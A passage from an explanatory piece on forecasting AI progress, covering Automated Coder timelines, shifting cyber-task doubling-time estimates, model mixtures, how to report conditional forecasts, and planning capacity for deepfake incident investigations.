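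Each forecaster chose their own weights for combining the three methods into a mixture. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement gives only limited support for that, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, Anthropic's growth influenced both the uplift and the revenue estimates, and the methods share one model of computing power and research. An error in a shared part would move all three dates together, so they would still agree. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured parameters that confirmed their existing views, though they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing.

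### A trend overtaken twice

A well-measured trend can quickly become out of date. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete doubled every 8 months. It later shortened this to 4.7 months, and newer AI models then exceeded the faster trend.

A doubling time of 8 months means growth by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two years. A doubling time of 4.7 months means growth by a factor of 5.9 in one year and 34 in two. If the 4.7-month estimate had held, a two-year forecast based on the 8-month estimate would have been too low by a factor of more than four.

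Weighting several smooth curves might not have prevented this error, because all of them could have continued the old rate at first. A forecaster can instead include a possible break in the mixture. METR's series has had one clear change of pace in about seven years. If such changes follow a Poisson process at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next two years is about 25%. Because this estimate rests on a single event, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 80%. Even so, 25% is a more defensible starting point than the zero implied by a single unbroken trend.

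### Reporting a forecast

A forecaster can give a single figure while the models roughly agree. Suppose two curves start with a doubling time of four months, but one has d = 1 and the other d = 0.92. Their horizons stay within a factor of two for about 19 months, but differ by a factor of 19 after 32 months. Since METR's usual measurement error is a factor of two, one forecast is enough for the first year and a half, and separate forecasts are more informative after that. The period is shorter for yearly incident totals. The linear and exponential intervals from the Stanford data overlapped for 2026 but were far apart by 2028.

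Beyond that point, a single interval has to include the disagreement between models. For the AIID in 2030, the earlier 95% intervals were 430 to 690 incidents for the linear model and 1,020 to 4,920 for the exponential model. An equal mixture of the two gives a 95% interval of about 450 to 4,300. This interval hides how little probability either model gives to totals between 700 and 1,000, so the two separate intervals should appear beside it.

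The list of candidate models is probably incomplete, so some probability should also go to outcomes that none of them predicts. Brendan Halstead, another AI Futures forecaster, has a model that gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown errors. This is nearly equivalent to giving 11% to 14% weight to a scenario in which no Automated Coder arrives before 2035.

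A forecaster should state the conditions of a forecast next to the number. The AI Futures forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. If a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push the date past 2030, Halstead's 60% becomes 45%. The forecaster should also state definitions, since the forecast changes depending on whether a month means 167 working hours or 720 hours.

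Stating the rules in advance gives forecasters less room to make their track record look better in hindsight. They can publish the candidate models, their weights, the data cut-off, the scoring rule, and the results that would lead them to reweight or drop a model. For example, they might halve the exponential model's weight if the next three record horizons are all more than twice its projection.

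The AI Futures Project compares actual AI progress with the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. Its estimate rose from about 65% of that pace in the spring to between 70% and 90% in a later update. Between the two estimates, the group removed some older predictions from the comparison and changed how it measured research uplift. It disclosed these changes, and they may well be improvements, but a reader cannot easily tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress. Publishing the later result under both the old and new rules would show this.

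Some decisions don't require precise model weights. Suppose an office is deciding how many deepfake incidents it should be able to investigate each month, and leaving one uninvestigated costs five times as much as the capacity to investigate it. Planning for Prophet's forecast of 16.4 instead of ARIMA's 8.8 means paying for the capacity to investigate 7.6 more incidents a month. The expected saving exceeds this cost whenever Prophet's scenario has a probability above 20%, so forecasters who give it 25%, 50% or 80% can all choose the same capacity.

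Planning for the average forecast of 9.3 would be a mistake under any of those weights. With equal weights on the three forecasts, its expected cost is about 21 units, compared with 16.4 for the larger capacity. Abraham and colleagues similarly suggest designing warning thresholds by weighing the cost of a false alarm against that of a missed rise. If the office could hire temporary staff within a month, it could start with the smaller capacity and expand once the counts stayed above 12, the top of ARIMA's interval, for several months in a row.
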